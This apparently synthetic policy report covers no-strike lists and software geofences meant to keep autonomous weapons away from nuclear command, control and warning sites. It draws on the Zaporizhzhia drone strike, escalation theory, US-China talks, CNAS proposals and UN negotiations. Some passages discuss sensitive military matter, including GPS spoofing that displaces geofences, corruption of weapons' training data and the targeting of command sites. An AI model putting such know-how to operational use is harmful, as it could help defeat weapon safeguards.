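# No-Strike Lists and Geofences to Keep Autonomous Weapons Away from Nuclear-Related Sites

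## What these limits are and why nuclear sites are singled out

States with nuclear weapons rely on radars, satellites, communication links and command posts to detect an attack and pass orders to their forces. Many of these sites are on land, in known places, within range of non-nuclear weapons, and an attack on one during a conventional war could look like the start of a nuclear war. Some analysts therefore propose that states build autonomous weapons so that they cannot attack such sites. The two main tools would be no-strike lists and geofences. A no-strike list is a maintained list of objects that forces may not attack. A geofence is a boundary stored in a weapon's software that the weapon must not cross, or within which it must not attack.

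### Autonomous weapons and the Zaporizhzhia strike

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, explains how this works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The weapon strikes when sensor readings such as heat, shape, movement or a radar signal match a "target profile", a generalised description of, say, one type of military vehicle. Whoever launches the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The set of profiles a weapon carries is its target library. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The definition covers mines and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. It excludes drones that only steer themselves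 or lock on to a target an operator has already picked.

One recent attack shows that such weapons are starting to be used against cities. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than twenty kilometres from the front, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated the attack, and the other press accounts repeat its findings, so they are not independent evidence.

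Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators say that no human chose the target. According to their account in Meduza (2026), the drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and the one that killed the three flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, in the wreckage. The module was not encrypted, so the experts could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code, which they said showed what kinds of object it had been trained to attack. They believe an operator sent the drone to a particular petrol station and the software then picked the exact target there, probably propane tanks.

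The drone was probably autonomous, but that judgment relies on one side's experts. The missing antennas are weak evidence, because a drone on a pre-programmed route doesn't need them either. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, shows that the readable code is stronger evidence. Nvidia confirmed that the module in the reporters' photographs was its product, but those photographs show two other drones that had failed to explode. The Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed civilians. Outlook India adds that Russia has not publicly confirmed any autonomous targeting. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold up, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of self-guiding AI.

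No treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons. In September 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a characterisation of them, and in November the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the group two years to draft an instrument. The states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, though *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief as saying that the way to one is "still open". The ICRC wants binding rules that would, among other things, limit the types of target and the geographic scope of autonomous weapons. Its main concern is civilians, but a no-strike list and a geofence would use the same two kinds of limit to protect a nuclear site.

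### How a list and a geofence would act

The law of war does not protect a nuclear command post or a warning radar as such. The ICRC classes military radars as military targets by nature, and notes that armed forces typically use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships. A state that puts an adversary's warning radar on a no-strike list is giving up a target it could normally attack lawfully. It could instead use a restricted target list, a weaker measure that names lawful targets that forces may attack only under stated conditions or with higher approval. An autonomous weapon that is out of contact with its commanders cannot get that approval in flight, so the restriction has to work as a ban unless someone lifts it before launch.

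An invented example shows the difference between a no-strike list and a geofence. A force sends twenty loitering munitions to hunt air-defence radars along a stretch of coast. An early-warning radar stands on a hill inside the search area. It is a long-range radar that detects incoming ballistic missiles and may trigger a nuclear response.

When planning an ordinary missile strike, a staff officer compares the target's coordinates with those on the no-strike list. The munitions have no target coordinates to compare, only a search area, a time window and a target library. The officer can still see that the hill lies inside the search area. She can then shrink the area, draw a geofence around the hill, or remove from the library any description that might fit the radar there. The ICRC argues that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over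 the whole area and period of its activity, and sparing a nuclear site requires the same kind of foresight.

The geofence is the main safeguard in flight. Software repeatedly compares the munition's estimated position with the stored boundary and turns the munition away, or keeps its warhead unarmed, when the two come too close. The ground, sea or air that the boundary puts off limits is the exclusion zone. The geofence depends on the position estimate, which most systems get from satellite navigation (GPS and its equivalents). An enemy can jam the signals, which blocks them, or spoof them, which replaces them with false ones. If spoofing shifts the estimate ten kilometres east, the munition will apply its boundary ten kilometres from the correct place. Stored terrain images, of the kind investigators found in Zaporizhzhia, give a second way to fix position, though holding a course to a petrol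 station is a less demanding test than keeping out of a zone. The no-strike list has little effect in flight unless someone can send the munition a new entry over a working radio link.

When the munition makes its final choice of target, its sensors have found an object that matches its target library. A geofence blocks the attack if the object's estimated position falls inside the zone. A no-strike list can store coordinates, in which case each entry works like a very small geofence. It can also store appearances, but then the munition has to carry descriptions of what it must spare as well as what it may hit, and tell them apart in seconds, perhaps through smoke or camouflage. Coordinates are far more dependable for a fixed radar. A wheeled missile launcher's coordinates go out of date as soon as it drives off, so protecting it requires either recognizing its appearance or drawing a zone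 large enough to cover everywhere it might be.

The "weapon" may not be a single object. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari describes networks in which one sensor finds a candidate target, another component validates it and a third attacks, with roles that change with circumstances. A limit stored only in the munition would miss errors made elsewhere, such as another sensor sending a false target position. An adversary cannot see any of this from outside. One possible remedy is attestation, a technical proof, usually cryptographic, that a device is running a stated piece of software.

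### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, links, command posts and people through which a state warns and orders its nuclear forces. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and early-warning radars pick up the missiles as they approach. Cables, radio and satellite links carry the data to command posts, where officers judge whether the attack is real and inform whoever can order a response. Transmitters on the ground or on aircraft then send the order to submarines, bombers, and missiles in silos or on trucks. If any part of this system fails, the forces may still be intact, but the state may not learn in time that it needs them, or may be unable to reach them.

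Much of this equipment is also used in conventional war. Radars, communications links and command posts that support both nuclear and conventional operations are called dual-use, and missiles, aircraft and vessels that can carry either kind of warhead are called dual-capable. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has done the most to develop the idea of entanglement, the mixing of nuclear forces and their support systems with non-nuclear ones. A Carnegie Endowment volume describes three dimensions of entanglement: delivery systems that can carry either kind of warhead, nuclear and non-nuclear forces that share bases and support, and non-nuclear weapons that threaten nuclear forces and their command systems.

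Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, judged that the American command system was relying more and more on dual-use equipment, and that the Russian and Chinese systems probably were too. Cost-cutting since the Cold War had also removed spare capacity from the American system, but there was too little public information to tell whether the same was true of the other two. Acton used Fylingdales, in northern England, as an example of how a warning site acquires a conventional role. In 2019 it was the only American ballistic missile early-warning radar likely to matter much in defending against non-nuclear missiles. That role gives an enemy an ordinary military reason to attack it. Acton expected more such radars to take on the role as states build longer-range conventional missiles.

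### From a conventional strike to nuclear use

Barry Posen, an American political scientist, named the central danger in his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*, which the Atlantic Council (2021) lists among the most important works on nuclear entanglement. Inadvertent escalation is escalation caused by a deliberate act, such as a strike on an intended target, when the attacker misjudges how the adversary will interpret it. Acton calls the typical trigger an "incidental attack", in which one side uses non-nuclear weapons against a dual-use command or warning asset to weaken the enemy's conventional operations.

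Acton's most concrete example is the Baltic, where NATO keeps limited forces and plans to reinforce them quickly if Russia attacks. He expected that the United States would probably try to buy time by striking targets deep inside Russia with conventional weapons, including command and communication sites. One of those strikes could destroy a radar that also watches for nuclear missiles.

With the radar gone, Russia has lost part of its missile warning. Its remaining sensors may not cover the gap, so a missile from that direction could arrive with less notice or none. The officers in the command post know the radar is gone but not why. In the first hour, a strike meant only to help NATO's aircraft get through would look much the same as one meant to blind Russia before a disarming attack on its nuclear forces, because anyone planning the disarming attack would also want to disable the radars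 first. Assurances from Washington would carry little weight, since an attacker planning to disarm Russia would offer them too.

If Russia believes it may lose its nuclear forces, it has a reason to use some of them while it can, or to make them harder to destroy by sending missile trucks out of their garrisons and submarines to sea. Dispersal is defensive, but the United States may detect it by satellite and interpret it as preparation to fire. Either government may also consider damage limitation, which means destroying an adversary's nuclear forces or their command system to reduce the harm they could do. This is easier while the attacker's sensors still work and before the other side has dispersed, so each side's precautions give the other more reason to act.

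Dual-capable missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, create a more direct risk of nuclear escalation. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines American forces hunting Chinese DF-26 missiles that they believe carry conventional warheads. If some are nuclear-armed, the United States could destroy part of China's nuclear force without having decided to.

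No war has run through this whole sequence, so the argument rests on doctrine, technical reasoning and guesses about how frightened leaders behave. Drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir in May 2024 and no nuclear use followed, so a strike on one warning radar need not set off the sequence. The danger depends heavily on whether the country attacked plans to launch its nuclear weapons while under attack or to retaliate afterwards. In 2019 China appeared to be considering launch under attack, and Acton thought that adopting it would make China more dangerous to strike in this way. He also thought that officials who know about the problem are less likely to misread an attack. Governments take the problem seriously. The United States' 2018 Nuclear Posture Review threatened possible nuclear use in response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems, a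 threat that Acton called disproportionate and likely to look like bluster.

### What autonomy adds

Acton's 2019 essay discusses anti-satellite weapons, cyber attacks and precise or very fast missiles, but not autonomous weapons. The case for treating autonomous weapons as a further danger extends his argument.

The case for these limits rests partly on the number of weapons involved. When each weapon needs an operator, the supply of operators limits how many a force can send at once. The drones that reached Zaporizhzhia came in waves, each carrying a computer that a hobbyist could afford. A few hundred weapons searching a wide area will meet more objects that nobody planned to attack than a few dozen missiles with fixed aim points, so even a small error rate will cause some wrong hits. Several warning or communication sites might be knocked out within minutes of each other, which would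 look much more deliberate than the loss of one radar. Speed makes this worse, because the side that launched the weapons may learn what they hit only after the other side has begun to react.

Armies want autonomy partly because jamming cuts the link between drone and operator. Without that link, however, commanders lose the usual remedy of recalling the weapon. If headquarters learns while the drone is in flight that its search area contains a nuclear command post, it cannot stop the drone from finishing its mission.

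Autonomous weapons may also fail to recognise a nuclear-related site. A pilot or drone operator who sees an unusually large radar face on the screen may stop and ask what it is, while a program trained to find radars will register a match. Often nothing visible marks a site as nuclear. A communications mast looks the same whether or not it also carries launch orders. The ICRC similarly argues that when civilian objects become lawful targets through their use, the decisive cues depend on context and are poorly suited to a generalised target profile. Human operators miss such cues too, and a tired crew under fire can attack a listed site by mistake. A working geofence applies on every sortie, but only to places that someone marked before launch.

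Autonomy also blurs Posen's concept of inadvertent escalation, which starts from a deliberate act. When an autonomous weapon strikes a warning radar, only the launch is deliberate, because nobody chose the radar as the target. The attacker's government could truthfully say so, but the victim would have to take its word for it after losing part of its warning system.

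## Proposals made so far and the forms a limit can take

A rule against attacking nuclear-related sites can be written into the weapon's software, given as an order to the commander who launches it, or adopted as a promise by the state that owns it. A software limit works even when nobody can reach the weapon, but it can fail if the code or the position estimate is wrong. An order applies earlier, when the commander chooses the search area and the target library, but she can forget or disregard it. A state's promise has no effect until the state turns it into orders and code. Most published proposals are for promises between states, and most of them don't mention nuclear sites.

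### The US-China dialogue of 2019–2020

Chinese and American experts discussed off-limits targets for AI weapons in an unofficial dialogue that began in Beijing in October 2019 and continued in Munich in February 2020 and online that October. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chairs a security institute at Tsinghua University, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who then ran the Brookings Institution in Washington, helped to lead the dialogue. The participants kept the talks confidential until December, when Fu and Allen (2020) each described them in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*.

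Allen lists "off-limits targets" as the first of four subjects. The participants asked whether AI-enabled weapons need new limits on which targets they may attack, and whether there should be "AI-free zones" or other geographic restrictions. They also discussed human oversight, the data used to train weapons, and the part the two countries should play in setting norms. One question about data was whether states should agree not to corrupt each other's training data in ways that make a system mistake civilian targets for military ones. This matters for no-strike lists in particular, because a weapon that recognises protected sites by their appearance would be open to the same kind of sabotage.

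Fu writes that the talks focused partly on how to define the boundaries of "off-limits areas". She worries that technical defects in AI may make it hard for attackers to restrict the range of their strikes, which could escalate a conflict. She reports that both sides wanted to limit the damage from such strikes for this reason. The Chinese participants also proposed grading weapons on a five-step scale of autonomy.

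The experts agreed on more testing, human oversight, compliance with the law of war and further talks. Neither account contains an agreed target or zone, or mentions warning radars or nuclear command posts as candidates. The dialogue was not binding, and Allen stresses that the shared understandings were the experts' own and not necessarily their governments'. The dialogue is evidence that well-connected people on both sides were willing to discuss places that should be off limits to AI weapons, but it does not show that Beijing or Washington would accept a list.

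### Exclusion zones in the CNAS reports

Two reports from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discuss off-limits areas in more detail. Both treat these areas as confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notifications, inspections and rules of behaviour that rival states use to try to avoid a war neither wants.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the American policy on autonomous weapons, wrote CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They suggest that states could agree to keep autonomous systems out of some areas because the systems may interact there in ways nobody anticipated. Their examples are a demilitarised zone, an airliner route, overlapping territorial claims, and other countries' exclusive economic zones, the waters in which a coastal state controls fishing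 and drilling, but not nuclear sites. The agreement would bind states and cover where autonomous systems go as well as what they attack.

Horowitz and Scharre point out that incidents are most likely in disputed areas, where a government that agrees to keep its forces out may seem to weaken its claim. This is less of a problem for nuclear sites. Nobody disputes Russia's ownership of the land under a warning radar deep inside the country, so a promise not to attack it concedes no territory. Such a promise could give up an advantage in wartime, though, which a rule about peacetime patrols would not.

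The nuclear measures in these proposals limit a state's own arsenal. Nuclear states would keep humans in control of every launch decision and would not put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, bombers or other craft that return to base. Neither measure restricts what a conventional drone may attack. But CNAS's 2021 report also explains that a state might want an automatic retaliation system (a "dead hand") because it fears a strike that kills its leaders before they can respond. An adversary that credibly committed to sparing the state's command posts would weaken that motive.

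Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, wrote the later report, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). It covers uncrewed aircraft, vessels and loitering munitions in the Indo-Pacific, both remotely controlled and autonomous. One of its recommendations is "defining potential exclusion zones for armed uncrewed systems". In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), Shugart explains that the two sides would define types of area where their uncrewed craft would be unarmed. He thinks neither side is likely to accept permanent restrictions on specific places, so one or both militaries would announce the zones when a crisis began.

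Shugart's zones would bind states and, through them, commanders. He does not propose writing the zones into weapon software, and he names no nuclear sites. Announcing zones in a crisis, as he suggests, would also be a problem for a nuclear limit. The new boundaries would have to be loaded onto weapons already in depots or aboard ships, so the means of doing that would have to exist beforehand. Permanent zones look more feasible for nuclear sites than for disputed waters, because a large warning radar stays in one place.

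Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a tabletop exercise in which CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution tested Shugart's wider package of measures. The exercise was set in the South China Sea six years in the future, with an American carrier group supporting the Philippines against Chinese incursions and large uncrewed forces deployed on both sides. The players concluded that the United States should adopt the measures even if China refused them, or accepted them and cheated. A game among invited experts is weak evidence of how governments would act in a war, and Shugart warns that the measures may not hold in a full-blown crisis. Both sides might then deliberately send uncrewed craft to apply pressure without risking lives. He also expects that large-scale combat would probably end any self-imposed limit on lethal autonomy.

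That prediction is a serious problem for anyone who wants to extend his zones to nuclear sites. Confidence-building measures mostly govern encounters between forces that are not yet fighting, but a ban on striking early-warning radars would matter most after fighting has started.

### A treaty on nuclear command systems

Proposals to protect nuclear command systems mostly concern the sites rather than the weapons. In *Attacking the Brain* (2025), Roc Iore, a graduate student and former Swiss Army officer, calls for a treaty covering all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Iore's argument, like Acton's, starts from the danger that a state may launch early if it thinks an adversary is blinding it.

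Under Iore's proposed treaty, states would agree not to attack or sabotage early-warning radars, disrupt the command infrastructure through cyberspace, or target key personnel. The treaty names at least one class of nuclear-related sites, which the Fu-Allen accounts and the CNAS zones do not. It would bind states and leave each government to decide how its commanders and weapons would comply. Iore doesn't discuss autonomous weapons.

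Iore expects critics to object that much of the infrastructure is dual-use and secret. He replies that agreements such as the Chemical Weapons Convention already regulate dual-use goods. The comparison is weak because that convention lets a state keep chemicals for industry while banning their use as weapons, so an honest government gives up little by complying. A state that complied with an NC3 treaty in wartime would have to spare a radar that might be helping to shoot down its missiles.

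Iore accepts that distrust makes a binding treaty impossible for now. He suggests starting with hotlines, expert meetings, or a unilateral gesture like the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991, in which the United States announced cuts to its nuclear forces without first negotiating a treaty. A code of conduct would be another intermediate step. Horowitz and Scharre discuss one for military AI in general, which could include specific rules without being legally binding. They warn that disagreement over details might derail it, and that a state that restrained itself while its adversary cheated would be vulnerable. They think democracies face more of this risk because their bureaucracies tend to make them comply with what they sign.

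None of these authors combines a nuclear no-strike rule with a requirement to build it into autonomous weapons. The pieces exist separately.

### American policy and the UN talks

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be able to complete an engagement within a period and geographic area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The directive therefore applies both to the commander, who sets the boundary, and to the software, which must keep the weapon within it. It does not list sites that weapons must avoid. A loitering munition that destroyed an early-warning radar inside its assigned area and on time would have met this requirement. The directive is also internal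 policy, which the department can change without anyone else's consent.

In UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, has two provisions that resemble a geofence. Under the first, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously. Under the second, they should limit its operation to a "defined perimeter" and restrict its use to military objects, to protect civilians.

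A perimeter of this kind confines a weapon to an area but does not keep it away from nuclear sites inside that area, as an exclusion zone would. In the earlier example of munitions hunting air-defence radars along a coast, the perimeter would enclose the whole search area, including the early-warning radar on the hill. Restricting the weapon to military objects would not protect the radar, because it is a military object. The draft does not list any nuclear sites, but two of its other measures would support a nuclear limit that a state had already chosen. Under the draft, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, so it could not learn to override a stored boundary. It should also have a means of timely deactivation, self-destruction, or both.

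The GGE on LAWS addressed these measures to states and said that states must take them into account in design, development and use, so the obligation would eventually extend to software. In December 2025 the draft was still provisional, because no part of it was final until the whole was. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries approved a later text on 5 September 2026 and that it was still unpublished the next day. Campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling.

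The states then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for the convention's review conference. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted to open negotiations on binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank during the final night. Around two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the rest of the phrase had been removed.

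Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account relies on what delegates said in the corridors. Other accounts support the result he reports. A News adds that the experts may recommend the instrument's legal status, including making it a binding protocol. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a binding text.

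Even if the expert group's two years of work end in a binding protocol, provisions like those of December 2025 would still allow a government to attack an adversary's early-warning radar with an autonomous weapon, as long as it followed the law of war. A state that wants to spare nuclear sites therefore has to set its own limits or reach a separate agreement with its adversary.

### Four forms compared

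Such a state could adopt a secret national rule, make a public pledge on its own, agree a list with the adversary or join a treaty. If all four cover the same sites, the state gives up the same targets under each, and the forms differ mainly in the further burdens they add. The times below are rough judgements.

| Form | Added cost | Speed | Reversibility | What the adversary learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
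| Secret national rule | Staff and software work | Days for an order; longer for new code | Easy and invisible from outside | Nothing directly, though it may notice which sites escape attack |
| Public unilateral pledge | Loss of trust if a weapon breaks it; the adversary may move other forces close to spared sites | Weeks or months | Possible at any time if the pledge reserves the right, but a public withdrawal may alarm the adversary | The kinds of site spared, usually without locations |
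| Agreed list | Negotiation, disclosure of one's own sites, disputes over entries | Months or years | Depends on the terms; both sides know when one suspends it | Which sites are covered, and where they are |
| Treaty | All of the above, plus ratification and probably demands for verification | Years | Slow, usually with a notice period | Definitions and duties, and possibly inspection data |

In the earlier coastal example, a secret rule would keep the twenty munitions away from the hill, but the radar crew would not know why the munitions had passed without attacking. If one struck the radar by mistake, the attacker could explain that it had always forbidden such strikes, but the victim would be hearing of the rule for the first time. With a public pledge, the victim could compare the attacker's behaviour over the preceding days with what it had promised. An agreed list would go further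 by naming the radar, so both governments would know in advance that a strike there was either a malfunction or a breach.

Shugart argues for a unilateral declaration. He told Breaking Defense that the United States "likely isn't giving away much" by making one, since it would probably program its drones to behave safely anyway. He also argues that a declaration would let the United States frame the debate, put pressure on China and remove at least one source of confusion, which would lower the risk of an accident even if others acted recklessly. In his essay, though, he concedes that an American first move might make China more suspicious.

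His argument about what a state gives up applies only partly here. A navy loses almost nothing when its drones avoid collisions, but one that promises to spare dual-use radars gives up targets it may need to attack, including the deep command and communication sites that Acton expected the United States to strike in a Baltic war. Outsiders also cannot readily check a weapon's rules of engagement, so any reassurance from a pledge would have to come largely from behaviour.

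Horowitz and Scharre offer two comparisons that help show when a pledge might last. Announcing a rule for autonomous systems can be like announcing that one will drive on the right, and others have reason to follow because everybody wants to avoid a crash. But rules can break down when obeying them is dangerous. Before the First World War, the law required warships to follow set procedures before attacking merchant ships. The rule collapsed because submarines could comply only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack. A pledge to spare a radar that only watches for nuclear missiles is closer to the driving rule, since blinding it brings little conventional benefit. If the radar also guides interceptors against the attacker's missiles, the pledge is closer to the submarine rule, and every salvo that fails to get through would add to the pressure to abandon it.

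Adversaries sometimes keep agreements. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear installations every year. CNAS's 2024 report describes a more mixed record for rules on military behaviour. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union made collisions rarer and less severe, but Soviet warships were still deliberately bumping American ships in the 1980s. India and China had agreed to restrict forces and weapons along their border, but their troops killed one another there in 2020, though largely with fists and clubs. None of these cases involved full-scale war, so they are weak evidence of whether a list would survive one.

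Shugart recommends that the United States begin with a declaration of its own, joined by allies where possible, then negotiate small additions to existing agreements with China, and only later attempt a fuller set of rules. He would keep a right to suspend at each stage, except that the fuller agreement's ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft could not be suspended. For nuclear sites, the secret rule must come before the declaration. If a government announced a pledge before its planners had a list and its weapons had the boundaries, it could not yet keep that pledge, and the first mistaken strike would look like proof of deception.

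## Deciding whether to spare an adversary's nuclear command and warning systems

Planners cannot write even a secret rule sparing an adversary's nuclear command and warning systems until their government decides whether to keep the option of attacking them, because a state that plans to destroy a command post will not bar its weapons from it.

The conflict is easiest to see in the United States, because the Pentagon gives Congress an unclassified summary of its nuclear targeting guidance. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) tells planners to maintain counterforce capabilities, meaning weapons that can destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before it uses them. The Obama administration asked for "significant counterforce capabilities" in 2013, as the Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts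 Obama’s Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy* noted. Acton's *Optimal Deterrence* lists the targets as missiles, submarines, bombers, nuclear bases, and the command and intelligence systems that serve them.

The 2024 guidance also requires planners to integrate non-nuclear weapons into nuclear plans where these can help. The summary does not name the weapons or mention drones, but a cheap autonomous weapon that could reach a command post would be an obvious candidate. An officer compiling a no-strike list might therefore find that nuclear planners want to target the same sites. The officer has no authority to resolve that conflict, which in the United States is up to the president, who issues the guidance, and the senior officials who review the plans.

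### The case for damage limitation

The argument starts from the possibility that deterrence fails. In *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy*, Soofer and Costlow (2022) point out that neither the 2013 nor the 2020 guidance expressed confidence that anyone could control a nuclear war, but that it would be imprudent not to try. Both versions therefore rejected minimum deterrence, which relies on a small retaliatory force and makes little provision for what happens if deterrence fails. A critic can accept all of this and still argue that the plan a government needs for a war it failed to prevent does not have to include attacks on the adversary's nuclear forces.

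Supporters of attacking these systems must also show that doing so would save many lives. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that accurate missiles and better sensors are making nuclear forces much easier to find and destroy. Brendan Green and Austin Long concluded that American intelligence tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War better than outsiders assumed. Command and warning sites are attractive targets in an attack on nuclear forces because they are fewer than the missiles they serve, and many cannot move. A missile does no damage if its crew never receives the order to fire, and a state that has lost its radars may not see incoming warheads in time to launch.

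Acton replies that adversaries' nuclear forces are too hard to destroy for attacks on their command and warning systems to bring a meaningful benefit. He cites Pentagon estimates that China had a little over 200 operational warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024, and will have more than 1,000 by 2030. An attack that destroyed 80 per cent of them would leave 120 out of 600, or 200 out of 1,000. China would presumably aim the remaining warheads at the most valuable targets, so the damage would fall by less than 80 per cent.

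A state that fears attacks on its command system can give field commanders authority to launch, or build an automatic retaliation system. Either step reduces what the attacker gains from such attacks and makes the war harder to stop. Under the 2024 guidance, planners are to seek an end to any conflict at the lowest possible level of damage, which requires that someone on the other side can still order the forces to cease fire.

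Damage limitation is also meant to protect allies. An ally may doubt that Washington would risk American cities to defend it, but would be less doubtful if the United States could destroy much of the force threatening those cities. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes damage limitation, says the policy's supporters believe that superiority at the higher levels of a nuclear war deters an enemy from responding effectively at the lower levels. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, draws on political scientist Vipin Narang's idea of a "downdraft effect", in which nuclear instability makes an adversary more reluctant to start a conventional war because the war might escalate.

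Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, doubts that the threat is believable, arguing that adversaries do not expect the United States to launch long-range weapons to wipe out an enemy's nuclear forces, according to an NBC News report excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Proliferation News 8/6/26* (2026). There is little evidence either way, since no nuclear-armed state has ever tried such a strike. Any deterrent effect comes from missiles and bombers, so a geofence on loitering munitions would not remove it.

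Defenders add that counterforce is more lawful and humane than threatening cities. The 2024 guidance rejects a "counter-value" approach, which means targeting what a society values, including its population, and requires every plan to comply with the law of war. But a country can give up counterforce without threatening cities. Acton would aim American nuclear weapons only at conventional forces and war-supporting industry, which he thinks the United States almost certainly targets already.

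### The case for restraint

Critics of damage limitation argue that threatening an adversary's nuclear forces makes nuclear war more likely, because the adversary may fire or disperse its weapons while it still can. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter applied this reasoning to China in 2016 and concluded that the United States should give up trying to limit the damage China could do, since the gain would be small and the pressure to escalate would grow. Caitlin Talmadge warned in 2017 that even a conventional American air and naval campaign would hit submarines, missiles and command networks that also serve China's nuclear force, and that Beijing might see the campaign as an attempt to disarm China.

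The 2024 US guidance tells the Pentagon to keep reducing any pressure on the United States to launch while under attack. Counterforce targeting puts the same kind of pressure on Russia and China.

A defender of current policy can answer that the adversary fears what American weapons can do. Those weapons could still hit the same sites after Washington changed its plans, and nobody in Moscow or Beijing can inspect an American target list. Washington would then be giving up a real capability to make a promise that the other side discounts. Acton's position is only a partial answer to this serious objection. He thinks the capability is worth little, because the American arsenal can already survive an attack and inflict unacceptable damage on any combination of enemies. On that view, the United States would lose little by giving it up, even if the adversary only partly believed the declaration.

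Acton also argues that counterforce drives an arms race, because each new Chinese or Russian warhead becomes another target for which the United States needs warheads. He accepts that China may keep building warheads regardless of what Washington does, and thinks the United States should let it spend the money.

Acton's recommendations are less strict about conventional weapons. He wants the United States to stop aiming nuclear weapons at nuclear forces, command systems and leaders, and to say so publicly. For conventional operations, which would include drone strikes, he asks planners only to weigh the pros and cons of avoiding attacks that could convince an adversary that its nuclear forces were next. His caution is understandable, since a dual-use radar may be helping to shoot down American aircraft. But accepting his whole case against nuclear counterforce does not settle whether to put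 that radar on a no-strike list.

*The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018), an alternative posture review published at Princeton, proposes removing opposing nuclear forces from the American target list and cutting the number of aimpoints from 905 to 445. The remaining targets include leadership facilities and communications networks. The review estimates that conventional and cyber weapons could handle 30 to 50 per cent of the list, and it describes cyber attack as a way to disrupt an adversary's command facilities in the earlier stages of a conflict. Geofences based on this posture would protect missile silos but leave command posts open to attack, even though losing one could cause the panic that the review seeks to avoid.

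American policy may be moving towards restraint. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) relays an NBC News report that a Pentagon review led by Colby will give less weight to damage limitation and more to limited nuclear options for regional wars. Colby said in August that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" the other, since both are nuclear-armed. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) welcomes the first change and opposes the second, and notes that Colby may not eliminate the damage limitation requirement. The strategy is secret, so a weapons designer could not yet assume that American planners had stopped targeting nuclear command and warning systems.

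### Declared thresholds

A government weighing the risk can start with what its adversaries have said would justify nuclear use. *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Foreign Ministry, English version, 2024), the doctrine President Putin approved in November 2024, lists the conditions that make nuclear use possible. They include an adversary's actions against critical state or military infrastructure, "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". The clause applies whatever weapon is used, so an attack by a small drone with a conventional warhead could meet it. Moscow itself would decide whether the loss of one early-warning radar disrupted its response.

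Two other conditions for Russian nuclear use bear on autonomous weapons. One is reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles, or "unmanned, hypersonic and other aerial vehicles" that then cross Russia's border. A large enough wave of drones could meet this condition before hitting anything, whatever geofences its software contained. The other is conventional aggression that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* points out that the 2020 doctrine set a higher bar, a threat to "the very existence of the state". Russia also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state takes part or supports it, so a nuclear state that supplies drones to a non-nuclear ally cannot assume that Russia would blame only the ally.

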